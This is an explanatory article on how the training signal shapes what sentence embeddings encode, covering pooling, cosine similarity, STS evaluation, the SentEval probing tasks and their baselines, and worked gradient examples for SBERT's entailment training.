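# How the training signal shapes what sentence embeddings encode, as measured by probing tasks

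## What is a sentence embedding, and what counts as a training signal?

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence. A neural network called an encoder computes the list, which has the same length whether the sentence has three words or forty. The list is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. Software can measure how close two of these points are, group them, or pass them to another program. In *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort the uses into judging whether two texts mean the same thing, finding texts relevant to a query, and supplying input to another system, such as a sentiment classifier.

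An encoder learns through training which numbers to assign to a sentence. Researchers have trained encoders on very different tasks, such as rebuilding a sentence, translating it, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing a word from its dictionary definition. Two encoders with the same design but trained on different tasks can therefore turn the same sentence into quite different vectors, and a property such as verb tense may be easy to read from one vector but hard to read from the other.

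### From words to one vector

The encoder first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The dog sleeps" has three tokens. The encoder then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per vocabulary entry. At this stage, "dog" has the same word vector in every sentence.

The encoder then mixes these vectors. Nearly all current encoders are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors to each token's vector. After a few layers, the vector for "dog" also depends on "sleeps", and the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. There is still one of these contextual vectors per token, so a longer sentence has more of them.

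Pooling reduces them to one. Zhang and colleagues write most versions of this step as a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the contextual vector of token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its weight. Suppose the contextual vectors had only two dimensions and came out as (1, 0) for "the", (3, 2) for "dog" and (2, 4) for "sleeps". Mean pooling sets every weight to 1/3 and yields (2, 2). Pooling by a single position gives one token a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so the last position yields (2, 4). Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension separately, here (3, 4), and so doesn't fit the formula with one weight per token.

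Which position to take the embedding from depends on the network. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, puts a special marker in front of every input. Because attention in BERT runs in both directions, the marker's vector can include information from the whole sentence. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's vector can do so.

For example, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model with 24 layers and 512 numbers per token. The model averages the token vectors, maps the average to 768 numbers with one matrix, and scales the result to length 1.

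### Comparing two vectors

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}.$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. If "The dog sleeps" is at (2, 2) and "A puppy naps" is at (3, 1), the sum is 2·3 + 2·1 = 8, the lengths are √8 and √10, and the cosine is about 0.89. A sentence about taxes at (2, −2) would score 0 against "The dog sleeps" because their vectors form a right angle. Scores range from −1 to 1 and don't depend on the vectors' lengths, so moving "The dog sleeps" to (4, 4) would leave both scores unchanged.

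Do these cosines agree with human judgment? That is what semantic textual similarity (STS) tests measure. People rate pairs of sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning), the encoder supplies a cosine for each pair, and the score is the correlation between the two columns, usually Spearman's. Spearman's correlation ignores the values and compares only the order. With $n$ pairs, no ties, and $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$,

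$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

*Comparison and Combination of Sentence Embeddings Derived from Different Supervision Signals* (Tsukagoshi, Sasano and Takeda, 2022) lists five rated sentence pairs, each with "A man is playing a guitar." as its first sentence. The cosine similarities come from BERT as released, SBERT (BERT with further training on entailment judgments) and DefSent (BERT with further training on dictionary definitions).

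| Second sentence | Human rating | BERT | SBERT | DefSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is playing the guitar. | 4.909 | 0.906 | 0.985 | 0.978 |
| A guy is playing an instrument. | 3.800 | 0.945 | 0.646 | 0.895 |
| A man is playing a guitar and singing. | 3.200 | 0.979 | 0.874 | 0.977 |
| The girl is playing the guitar. | 2.250 | 0.900 | 0.747 | 0.831 |
| A woman is cutting vegetable. | 0.000 | 0.890 | 0.290 | 0.595 |

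The human ratings rank the pairs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from top to bottom. BERT's cosines rank them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. The squared differences are 4, 0, 4, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − (6·8)/(5·24) = 0.6. The same formula gives 0.7 for SBERT and 0.9 for DefSent. Five hand-picked pairs are no evidence about which encoder is better, but they do show that ρ ignores the size of the cosines and uses only their order. BERT gives a cosine of 0.890 to the sentences about a guitarist and a woman cutting vegetables, which people rated 0, but this doesn't lower ρ because the pair still ranks last.

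(Papers often print ρ multiplied by 100. Tsukagoshi and colleagues also warn that the score on several merged datasets isn't the average of the separate scores, and can even fall below the lowest of them.)

### The training signal

A training signal is the combination of the data fed into a network, a target that the output should match, and a loss, which is a formula that turns the mismatch into a single number. The training procedure calculates how each weight in the network affects the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

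All three belong in the definition because changing any one of them can change what the encoder learns. Natural language inference (NLI), for example, is the task of labelling a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A developer can train an encoder to predict those labels, or can create a different signal from the same sentences by treating each entailment pair as a match and training the encoder to place matches close together. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can recast nearly all labelled datasets as matched pairs, for instance by treating texts that share a class label as matches.

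When the loss depends on the pooled vector, training pushes the vector to encode whatever information helps reduce the loss. Other information may remain or fade, and the loss alone usually doesn't determine which.

The training signal is easy to confuse with three other influences on the vector. One is architecture, meaning the type of network and its pooling. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) treats the choice of network and the choice of training task as separate questions. It compares seven architectures trained on the same NLI data by testing their vectors on other tasks, such as sentiment classification. Average accuracy on those tasks ranged from 78.6% for a plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running state, to 83.7% for a version that reads in both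 directions and uses max pooling. Replacing max pooling with mean pooling in that last network lowered the average by two points. The effect of the training signal is therefore hard to isolate when pooling also varies.

In pretraining, a network learns from large amounts of raw text before anyone trains it for a specific purpose. Fine-tuning is the later, more specific training. Pretraining has its own signal, generally the prediction of missing or upcoming words, so a fine-tuned encoder has had at least two signals. But when researchers compare fine-tuned encoders that share a pretrained starting point, "the training signal" means the one used in fine-tuning.

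An encoder may also start from existing word vectors. Conneau and colleagues used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, which other researchers had computed from web text, and kept them fixed. These vectors carry a lot of information by themselves. A simple classifier sorted questions into six types with 83.6% accuracy using a plain average of the word vectors, and with 85.8% accuracy using the output of a recurrent encoder that had random weights and no sentence-level training.

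### The main families of signal

Many of the older training signals use a second network, the decoder, which generates output from the sentence vector. In reconstruction, the target output is the original sentence, though the encoder sometimes receives a version with words missing or out of order. In SkipThought, a method from 2015, the target is the sentences before and after the original in running text. In translation, it is the sentence in another language, and in parsing, it is the sentence's grammatical structure, for example as a string of brackets around phrases. All of these can use the same loss, which penalises the decoder for giving the correct next symbol a low probability, so they differ in the data and the target.

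NLI training uses a small classifier instead of a decoder. The classifier receives the vectors of both sentences and picks one of three labels. The dataset that Conneau and colleagues used has 570,000 pairs that people wrote and labelled. In definition training, the encoder receives a dictionary definition, such as "a domestic animal that barks", and the model has to predict the word "dog".

Language modelling means predicting a word from its context, either a hidden word within a text or the next word. Its loss normally applies to the vectors of individual tokens, so it doesn't require a good vector for the whole sentence. Contrastive training pulls together the vectors of matched texts, such as a question and its answer, and pushes apart those of unmatched texts.

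### From recurrent encoders to large language models

Between about 2015 and 2018, most sentence encoders were recurrent networks trained from scratch on top of pretrained word vectors, and researchers had not settled on the best training signal. Conneau and colleagues report that a 2016 comparison by Hill and others found that translation, dictionary definitions and image captions all produced clearly worse sentence vectors than SkipThought's signal, neighbouring sentences, which need no human labels. InferSent, the encoder Conneau and colleagues trained on natural language inference (NLI), then beat SkipThought with far less data.

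In 2019 Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned BERT on NLI pairs to make Sentence-BERT, or SBERT, and for several years the standard recipe was to fine-tune a pretrained BERT-type model briefly. From late 2023 developers increasingly replaced BERT with large language models, and other parts of the recipe sometimes changed too, as in the GTE series of open models, which Zhang and colleagues list by release. In July 2023 GTE used BERT, with at most 335 million parameters, mean pooling and a contrastive loss. By June 2025 it used Qwen3, with up to 8 billion parameters, last-token pooling and two more loss terms. If the two versions produce different vectors, it is hard to say which change was responsible.

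A large language model doesn't automatically produce good sentence vectors. One reason, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-based Embeddings*, is that training shapes the final vector at each position to predict the next token. In one of their examples, a sentence about a merger and one about a surgical patient both end in "done", so the vectors just before that word may be close together although the sentences have little in common. Using a larger model doesn't obviously fix this. Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, tested whether the vectors from 16 encoders behave sensibly when sentences overlap, combine or differ, and SBERT did better than much larger models. Several of those larger models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, were plain language models with no training for embeddings, so the result is as much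 about training signal as about size.

The leading embedding models of 2026 get that extra training, and the ones with published details mostly start from large language models. Google initialised its model from Gemini (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*). NVIDIA (2026) built Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which led the multilingual RTEB retrieval leaderboard on July 16, from Mistral's Ministral 3. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that the wider Nemotron family held the state of the art on RTEB at the end of November. EmbeddingGemma 2 comes from Gemma 4, and the fully open models in *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) come from Qwen3.5. Smaller BERT-type encoders remain in wide use. Google's and NVIDIA's models resemble them in design, since both let attention run in both directions and then average the token vectors, much as SBERT does.

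Training signals have become more complicated. EmbeddingGemma 2 was first trained on roughly 2.3 trillion tokens, mostly by distillation, which here means copying the vectors of the larger Gemini Embedding 2. A second, mainly contrastive stage used about 600 billion tokens and different data. To test whether the switch mattered, Schechter Vera and colleagues trained the model from the same checkpoint for the same number of steps in two ways. With more distillation it scored 52.3 on a benchmark of image, video and document tasks, and with the new stage it scored 55.5. Nearly all the gain was on images and video, while document scores didn't change. This is a fairly clean test of a changed signal, but the benchmark measures how useful the vectors are, so it doesn't show what information in them changed.

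Tsukagoshi and colleagues asked how the training signal changes the information in a sentence embedding. They compared SBERT and DefSent, an unusually well-matched pair because both fine-tune the same pretrained models and pool in the same way. SBERT learns from entailment labels, while DefSent learns from dictionary definitions. Their embeddings may differ in whether a classifier can still recover the sentence's length, the tense of its main verb, or which words it contained.

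## How does a probing test find out what a vector contains?

A probing test checks whether sentence vectors contain information about a property, such as verb tense. Researchers take sentences whose tense is known, turn each into a vector, and train a small classifier, the probe, to tell past from present using only the vectors. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain something that correlates with tense.

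1. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change. Otherwise, training the probe could also add the property to the vectors.
2. Run labelled sentences through the encoder and store the vectors. The labels can come from people, from a parser (a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure) or, for a property like length, from simple counting.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the vectors. The probe never receives the sentence itself.
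4. Test the probe on sentences that were not in its training data, and record the percentage it gets right.
5. Compare that accuracy with baselines, such as always guessing the commonest label, counting words without any encoder, or using an encoder with random weights.

An early experiment shows why the baselines matter. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) labelled 10,000 English sentences as active or passive and turned them into vectors with the encoder of an English-to-French translation system. They trained a probe on 9,000 of the vectors and tested it on the other 1,000, where it got 92.8% right. A probe trained on vectors from an auto-encoder, which learns by reconstruction, got 82.7% right. A program that always answered "active" would have done just as well, because 82.8% of the sentences were active.

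### What the probe computes

The simplest common probe is logistic regression. For a two-way choice such as past or present, it multiplies each entry of the vector $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{past} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

Suppose "The dog sleeps" is at (2, 2), "The dog slept" is at (2, 4), and training has produced the weights $w$ = (−1, 2) and $b$ = −3. For "The dog sleeps", the sum is −2 + 4 − 3 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 for "past", so the probe classifies the sentence as "present". For "The dog slept", the sum is −2 + 8 − 3 = 3 and the probability is 0.95, so the probe classifies it as "past". A straight line separates the points classified as "present" from those classified as "past". With more dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface.

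With more classes, each class gets its own row of weights. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probe the vectors inside a language model with

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W(h - \bar{h}) + b\right),$$

where $h$ is the vector, $\bar{h}$ is the average vector of the training data, and $W$ has one row per class. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A probe of this kind isn't always tiny. To pick one of 1,000 words from InferSent's 4,096-dimensional vectors, it needs about 4.1 million weights.

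A linear probe can only find a property that a flat surface separates. Suppose an encoder put past-tense sentences at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and present-tense sentences at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The position would determine the tense, but no straight line would classify more than three of the four points correctly. A multi-layer probe first computes intermediate values, called hidden units, with a non-linear function. Here one hidden unit could compute max(0, $x_1 + x_2$) and another max(0, $-x_1 - x_2$). Their sum is 2 at both past-tense points and 0 at both present-tense points, so a threshold on the sum separates the tenses.

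The choice of probe usually matters little in practice, according to Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, the source of the ten probing tasks that most later work uses. They ran both kinds of probe on the same vectors. For one translation encoder, the multi-layer probe was better by more than three points on only three of nine tasks, with the largest gain, 6.0 points, on the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. For the 1,000-word task, logistic regression was consistently better, and they report only its results.

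A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) assume that if they can't train a classifier to predict a property from a vector, the vector doesn't encode it, or at least not in a useful way. That last qualification matters, as the auto-encoders tested by Shi and colleagues show. They could reproduce English sentences almost word for word, so their vectors must have contained whatever distinguishes an active sentence from a passive one. Shi and colleagues point out that one could recover this distinction by decoding the vector into a sentence and parsing it, yet logistic regression couldn't detect it. A low score therefore shows only that this particular probe couldn't detect the property. Even when a probe scores high, the model may not use the property, as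 Wang and colleagues note.

### From three tasks to ten

Two tasks in the later suite come from the 2016 translation study. One tests for the tense of a sentence, and the other for the sequence of phrases at the top of its grammatical tree. Shi and colleagues again had only 9,000 training sentences for each. Adi and colleagues tested simpler properties with more data, using 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, 150,000 of them for training. They set three tasks. In the length task, the probe predicted which of eight length ranges a sentence fell into. In the word-content task, it received a sentence vector and a word vector and predicted whether the word occurred in the sentence. In the word-order task, it received a sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first.

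Adi and colleagues got their most useful results from a plain average of word vectors, an encoder that would not be expected to do well at two of these tasks. The probe identified the correct range of sentence lengths 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the number of dimensions, even though averaging divides by the number of words. Always guessing the most common range would have been right 20.1% of the time. To test whether the probe was relying on words that tend to occur in long sentences, they replaced every word with a random one, and accuracy fell only slightly.

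The better explanation is geometric. If the entries of the word vectors behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, then the average of $n$ such vectors in $d$ dimensions has an expected squared length of

$$\frac{d s^2}{n}.$$

Under this assumption, the average vector for a 20-word sentence is about half as long as the one for a 5-word sentence. Real words aren't independent, but the averaged vectors did get shorter as sentences got longer. A vector's length isn't a weighted sum of its entries, so a linear probe should have trouble reading it. Later results from Conneau and colleagues fit this. On averaged word vectors, their linear probe scored 54.8% on sentence length and their multi-layer probe 66.6%, a much bigger gap than on any other task with those vectors.

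On the word order test, the probe got 70% right with averaged vectors, 20 points above chance, even though an average is the same whatever order the words come in. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two word vectors, its score fell by only about three points. The probe had mostly learned that some English words tend to come before others, which requires no information about the sentence. When the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence, the score for averaged vectors dropped to chance.

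This is a good reason not to give the probe extra word vectors. Conneau and colleagues required each task to need only a single sentence vector as input. They also wanted enough data to train multi-layer probes, and controls for cues, such as sentence length, that could reveal the answer.

### The two halves of SentEval

The ten tasks became part of SentEval, a toolkit that Conneau and Kiela (2018) had originally built to standardize the evaluation of sentence embeddings. Research groups had each been using their own scripts and settings, often on small datasets where a minor difference in set-up could change the result. SentEval fixed the datasets, the classifiers and most of the settings. A user writes a function that turns a batch of sentences into vectors, and the toolkit runs the evaluation.

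Its original half consists of downstream tasks, practical tasks that take the embeddings as input. Several need one sentence at a time:

- deciding whether a film or product review is positive or negative ("We tried it out christmas night and it worked great.");
- telling subjective from objective sentences;
- judging whether a short phrase, such as "would like to tell", expresses a positive or negative opinion;
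- sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for ("What are the twin cities?" calls for a city).

Other tasks use pairs of sentences, including entailment, paraphrase detection and rating how related two sentences are. For entailment, the classifier receives the vectors $u$ and $v$, their absolute difference $|u - v|$ and their entry-by-entry product $u * v$. If $u$ = (2, 2) and $v$ = (3, 1), it receives eight numbers: 2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 6, 2. The STS tests use only the cosine between the two sentence vectors, so they need no classifier. Another task is matching images with captions.

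Sentiment classification and tense probing both train a small classifier on frozen vectors and test it on held-out sentences, and differ mainly in the label it predicts. One SentEval example of a subjective sentence is "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but doesn't need to." It's hard to say what information a classifier would need to label this sentence correctly, so success at the task reveals little about the vector. A classifier may also rely on shortcuts. Conneau and colleagues cite earlier work in which checking for negation words gave good accuracy on SICK, one of SentEval's entailment datasets. Probing tasks test for much narrower information, so their scores are easier to interpret. By mid-2018, Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018) were testing eleven embeddings on both downstream and probing tasks in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*.

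### The ten probing tasks

The examples for top constituents, bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion come from the 2018 paper, while the others are simple illustrations.

| Task | Classes | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 6 | The range that the number of words falls in | "She closed the heavy door": shortest range |
| Word content | 1,000 | Which word from a fixed list the sentence contains | "He lit the old lantern": "lantern", if it is on the list |
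| Tree depth | 8 | The number of levels in the grammatical tree | "I know that you think that he lied": deep for its length |
| Top constituents | 20 | The sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared.": adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop |
| Bigram shift | 2 | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | "What you are doing out there?": yes |
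| Tense | 2 | The tense of the main verb | "She closed the heavy door": past |
| Subject number | 2 | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | "The dogs chase the cat": plural |
| Object number | 2 | Whether the main verb's object is singular or plural | "The dogs chase the cat": singular |
| Semantic odd man out | 2 | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | "... if it was real or a spoonful": yes (it was "ploy") |
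| Coordination inversion | 2 | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories": yes |

Conneau and colleagues call length and word content surface tasks, because anyone could solve them by looking at the words without knowing any grammar. They class tree depth, top constituents and bigram shift as syntactic, and the other five as semantic. They admit that the line between syntactic and semantic is somewhat arbitrary. They count tense as semantic because their encoders treat "closes" and "closed" as unrelated symbols and have no access to the endings.

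All the sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus and are 5 to 28 words long. The Stanford Parser supplies grammatical labels for the tasks that need them. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training the probe, 10,000 for choosing its settings, and 10,000 for testing it.

The researchers put most of their work into preventing probes from using shortcuts. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so a probe could guess tree depth from length. To prevent this, they chose sentences for the tree-depth task so that depth and length were not correlated. This seems to have worked, since a classifier given only sentence length scores 18.1% on tree depth, close to the 17.9% from always guessing the most common depth. For coordination inversion, they balanced the lengths of the clauses.

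Word overlap between training and test sentences is the other big shortcut. If "closed" were the main verb in both, the probe could memorise that "closed" means past. So in the tense task, no verb form is the target in both training and test sentences, and the two number tasks follow the same rule for nouns. In the odd-man-out task, a random replacement would often create a word pair that hardly ever occurs, so the researchers picked replacements whose pairs with the neighbouring words are about as frequent as the original pairs. For the word content task, they chose 1,000 mid-frequency words, ranked 2,000 to 3,000 in the corpus, and kept only sentences that contain exactly one of them.

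### How to read a score

Conneau and colleagues report these baselines, in per cent, without using a sentence encoder. "Word counts" is a Naive Bayes classifier, which learns how strongly each word is associated with each label. "Averaged vectors" is a probe on the average of pretrained fastText word vectors. The probe is multi-layer for every task except word content, where it is linear.

| Task | Commonest label | Word counts | Averaged vectors | Estimated human bound |
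|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 100 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| Bigram shift | 50.0 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 98.0 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Semantic odd man out | 50.0 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 81.2 |
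| Coordination inversion | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 85.0 |

(The paper describes all the datasets as balanced, but guessing the commonest label would then score 16.7 on length and 12.5 on tree depth, so the balance must be approximate there.)

On the tense task, a classifier given only word counts scores 77.7, where chance is 50.0, even though the main verbs in the test sentences never served as main verbs in training. This is possible because sentences often contain more than one verb. In "She whispered that he lied", the classifier can get the tense right from "lied", one of the words it most strongly linked to the past, without any information about "whispered".

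Averaged word vectors do better still, at 89.1. For a linear probe, the reason is visible in the algebra. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of the word vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$w \cdot \bar{x} + b = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i + b).$$

The probe in effect gives every word its own score for pastness and averages the scores. Word vectors contain information about tense, so a past-tense verb that was missing from the training data can still get a high score because its vector resembles those of other past-tense verbs. Word counts can't do that. The average then mostly follows the tense that is commonest in the sentence, and in 95.2% of the test sentences this is also the tense of the main verb. (The 89.1 is for a multi-layer probe, but a linear one gets 87.8, so this account covers nearly all of it.)

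So a high tense score is weak evidence that an encoder has found the main verb. Only about 480 of the 10,000 test sentences have a main verb that differs in tense from the majority, so an encoder could get all of them wrong and still score 95. None of the 24 combinations of encoder and training in the 2018 comparison scored above 91.5, which is 2.4 points more than averaged vectors scored. The majority explains scores on the number tasks less completely. The subject's number matches the majority in only 75.9% of sentences, but averaged vectors score 82.1. They must contain other cues as well, perhaps from verb forms such as "were", which depend on the subject.

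The tense score of 89.1 is also odd because it is higher than the human bound of 85.0. The bound measures how often the parser's labels are right, not how well people do the task. One of the researchers, who had linguistic training, checked the labels on 200 test sentences per task and found that 85% of the tense labels were right. A probe that always gave the true tense would be marked wrong wherever the parser's label was wrong, so it would score about 85.

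To score above the bound, a probe has to make some of the same mistakes as the parser. If their mistakes were unrelated, a probe that gave the true tense 90% of the time would score 0.9 · 0.85 + 0.1 · 0.15, or 78%. But the parser also labelled the 100,000 training sentences, and its errors probably follow patterns, which a probe can learn and be marked correct for repeating in the test. Conneau and colleagues give this explanation for an encoder that had learned to produce the same parser's trees and scored above the bound on most of the tasks that depend on the parser. For the averaged vectors, part of the excess may be noise, because the 85% comes from 200 checked sentences and has a margin of error of about five points either way.

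Among the other tasks, length and word content have an assumed human bound of 100, since a patient person could always find the answer. For bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion, crowd workers judged 1,000 sentences per task, and the bound comes from their majority verdict. People fall short of 100 on these tasks partly because some altered sentences still read naturally. For example, "He pulled out the large round onion" originally had "cork" instead of "onion", but a reader would have no reason to think the word had been changed.

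The baselines are most informative on bigram shift. Averaging discards word order, and averaged vectors score 50.8, almost exactly chance. An encoder that scores well above this must encode some information about word order. The same comparison is much less informative on tense or word content, because averaged vectors already score near the top on those tasks.

### What the ten tasks leave out

Conneau and colleagues don't claim the set is exhaustive, and it has some large gaps. No task directly tests whether a vector captures negation, such as the difference between "She will sing" and "She will not sing." No task covers semantic roles (who does what to whom) either. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same length, words, tree and tense, and both have a singular subject and object, so all ten labels would be identical.

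The suite is also only in English. Its developers expected other languages to be fairly easy to add, since programs generate the tasks, but left this to future work. *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (2022) describes a Spanish SentEval that keeps the original pipeline and replaces the downstream datasets with Spanish equivalents. For *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), researchers translated the English sentences from four of the probing tasks (length, tree depth, top constituents and coordination inversion) into French and Chinese. They recomputed labels that depend on surface form or grammar, because a translation can have a different number of words or a different tree. Coordination inversion seems the riskiest to translate, because its label stays valid only if the translation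 keeps the clauses in their given order.

Some encoders can't be tested on the whole suite. The encoder in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) builds its vector along a sentence's grammatical structure, so it needs a usable parse. Half the sentences in the bigram shift and odd man out tasks are deliberately faulty, which can disrupt parsing, so the paper leaves out both tasks. This removes one of the few tasks on which averaged word vectors score at chance.

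### Probing the layers of language models

Researchers still use these tasks in 2026, often on models that were not trained to produce sentence embeddings. They can train a separate probe on each layer of a large language model to see which layer a property is easiest to read from.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, probed six language models from the OPT and Pythia families, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know why the middle layers of such models best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. They used the last token's vector as the sentence vector and trained a linear probe for each layer and task, using the original 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences. The largest model has 40 layers, so five tasks required 200 probes for that model alone.

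Two of the five tasks, word content and sentence length, tested surface properties. Accuracy on the other three, bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion, peaked in the middle layers, near the point where the vectors had the highest intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent ways in which they vary). Accuracy on the surface tasks showed no such peak and fell in later layers. This fits the idea that the last layers of a language model are mainly specialised for predicting the next token. A probing score for a language model therefore depends a lot on the layer, and a low score at the last layer doesn't show that the model never computed the property.

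Some layer-by-layer studies lack controls like those in the 2018 suite. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) cite the suite as a basis for probing, but used 40 sentences of their own, half idiomatic ("bite the bullet") and half conventional ("the dog is outside"). They averaged the token vectors at each layer of two models with about a billion parameters each, kept 15 dimensions, and trained logistic regression to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose with depth and peaked at 97.5%, or 39 of the 40 sentences. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at the input layer, at 85%, and fell towards chance by the final layer.

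Bollepally and colleagues checked that their best scores were better than scores with shuffled labels. But the probe reached 85% accuracy at Gemma's input layer, where attention has not yet mixed the tokens. The sentence vector there is just an average of word vectors, so the probe can only use which words occur. An idiom's meaning depends on the words together, so the probe must be using some other difference between the two sets of 20 sentences, such as their vocabulary or length. The later layers of both models may contain real information about idioms, but these accuracies can't show that without a control for word choice.

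## How do entailment labels and dictionary definitions act on the vector?

SBERT and DefSent both pool a sentence into a vector $u$ and pass it to an output layer. SBERT's output layer predicts one of three labels for a pair of sentences, while DefSent's predicts one word, out of about 30,000, for a single definition. Fine-tuning changes the encoder only through the error in that prediction, so each signal's effect depends on how the error propagates from the output layer back to $u$.

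### From InferSent to SBERT

A network can classify entailment by processing both sentences together, or by encoding each one separately and comparing the two vectors. Conneau and colleagues chose separate encoding for InferSent because they wanted an encoder that would also work on single sentences. Its encoder processes the premise (the first sentence) without access to the hypothesis (the sentence that may follow from it), so the premise's vector has to contain whatever a likely hypothesis might depend on.

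InferSent runs both sentences through the same recurrent encoder to get $u$ and $v$. It joins $u$, $v$, $|u - v|$ and $u * v$ into one vector, as SentEval later did for its entailment task, and feeds that vector to a classifier with 512 hidden units and three outputs. Training adjusts the classifier and the encoder together.

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, put BERT in place of the recurrent encoder. Their motive was mainly speed. BERT normally compares two sentences by reading them together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on the hardware they used. With one vector per sentence, it takes about five seconds. They also simplified the classifier by dropping the product and the hidden layer:

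$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u u + W_v v + W_d |u - v|).$$

Each $W$ has three rows, one per label, and as many columns as $u$ has entries. BERT-base produces 768-dimensional vectors, so the classifier adds only 6,912 weights in total. Reimers and Gurevych trained these weights together with BERT in a single pass over about a million pairs. After training, only the encoder is kept.

### How an entailment label moves the vector

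The loss is the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct label. Let $z$ be the three scores that go into the softmax, and let $y$ be a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Since $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the correct value:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y.$$

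The vector $u$ affects the scores through $W_u u$ and through $W_d |u - v|$. An entry of $|u - v|$ grows with $u$ where $u$ is the larger of the two and shrinks where $u$ is the smaller. Writing these signs into a diagonal matrix $S = \mathrm{diag}(\mathrm{sign}(u - v))$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (W_u + W_d S)^\top (p - y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (W_v - W_d S)^\top (p - y).$$

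(InferSent's gradient is messier because of its hidden layer and the product term.)

In this example, the premise "A puppy naps" is at $u$ = (3, 1), the hypothesis "The dog sleeps" is at $v$ = (2, 2), and the correct label is entailment. To keep the arithmetic short, $W_u$ and $W_v$ are zero, and $W_d$ has the rows (−½, −½) for entailment, (0, 0) for neutral and (½, ½) for contradiction. The absolute difference is (1, 1), so the scores are −1, 0 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The error $p - y$ is (−0.91, 0.24, 0.67), and the gradient is (0.79, −0.79) at $u$ and the opposite, (−0.79, 0.79), at $v$.

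Training moves against the gradient. A step of half its size would take $u$ to (2.61, 1.39) and $v$ to (2.39, 1.61), so the sentences move closer together and the probability of entailment rises from 0.09 to 0.27. If the correct label were contradiction, the gradient at $u$ would be (−0.21, 0.21) and the sentences would move apart. (Training can't actually move a vector directly. It changes the encoder's weights, which then move the vector roughly this way.)

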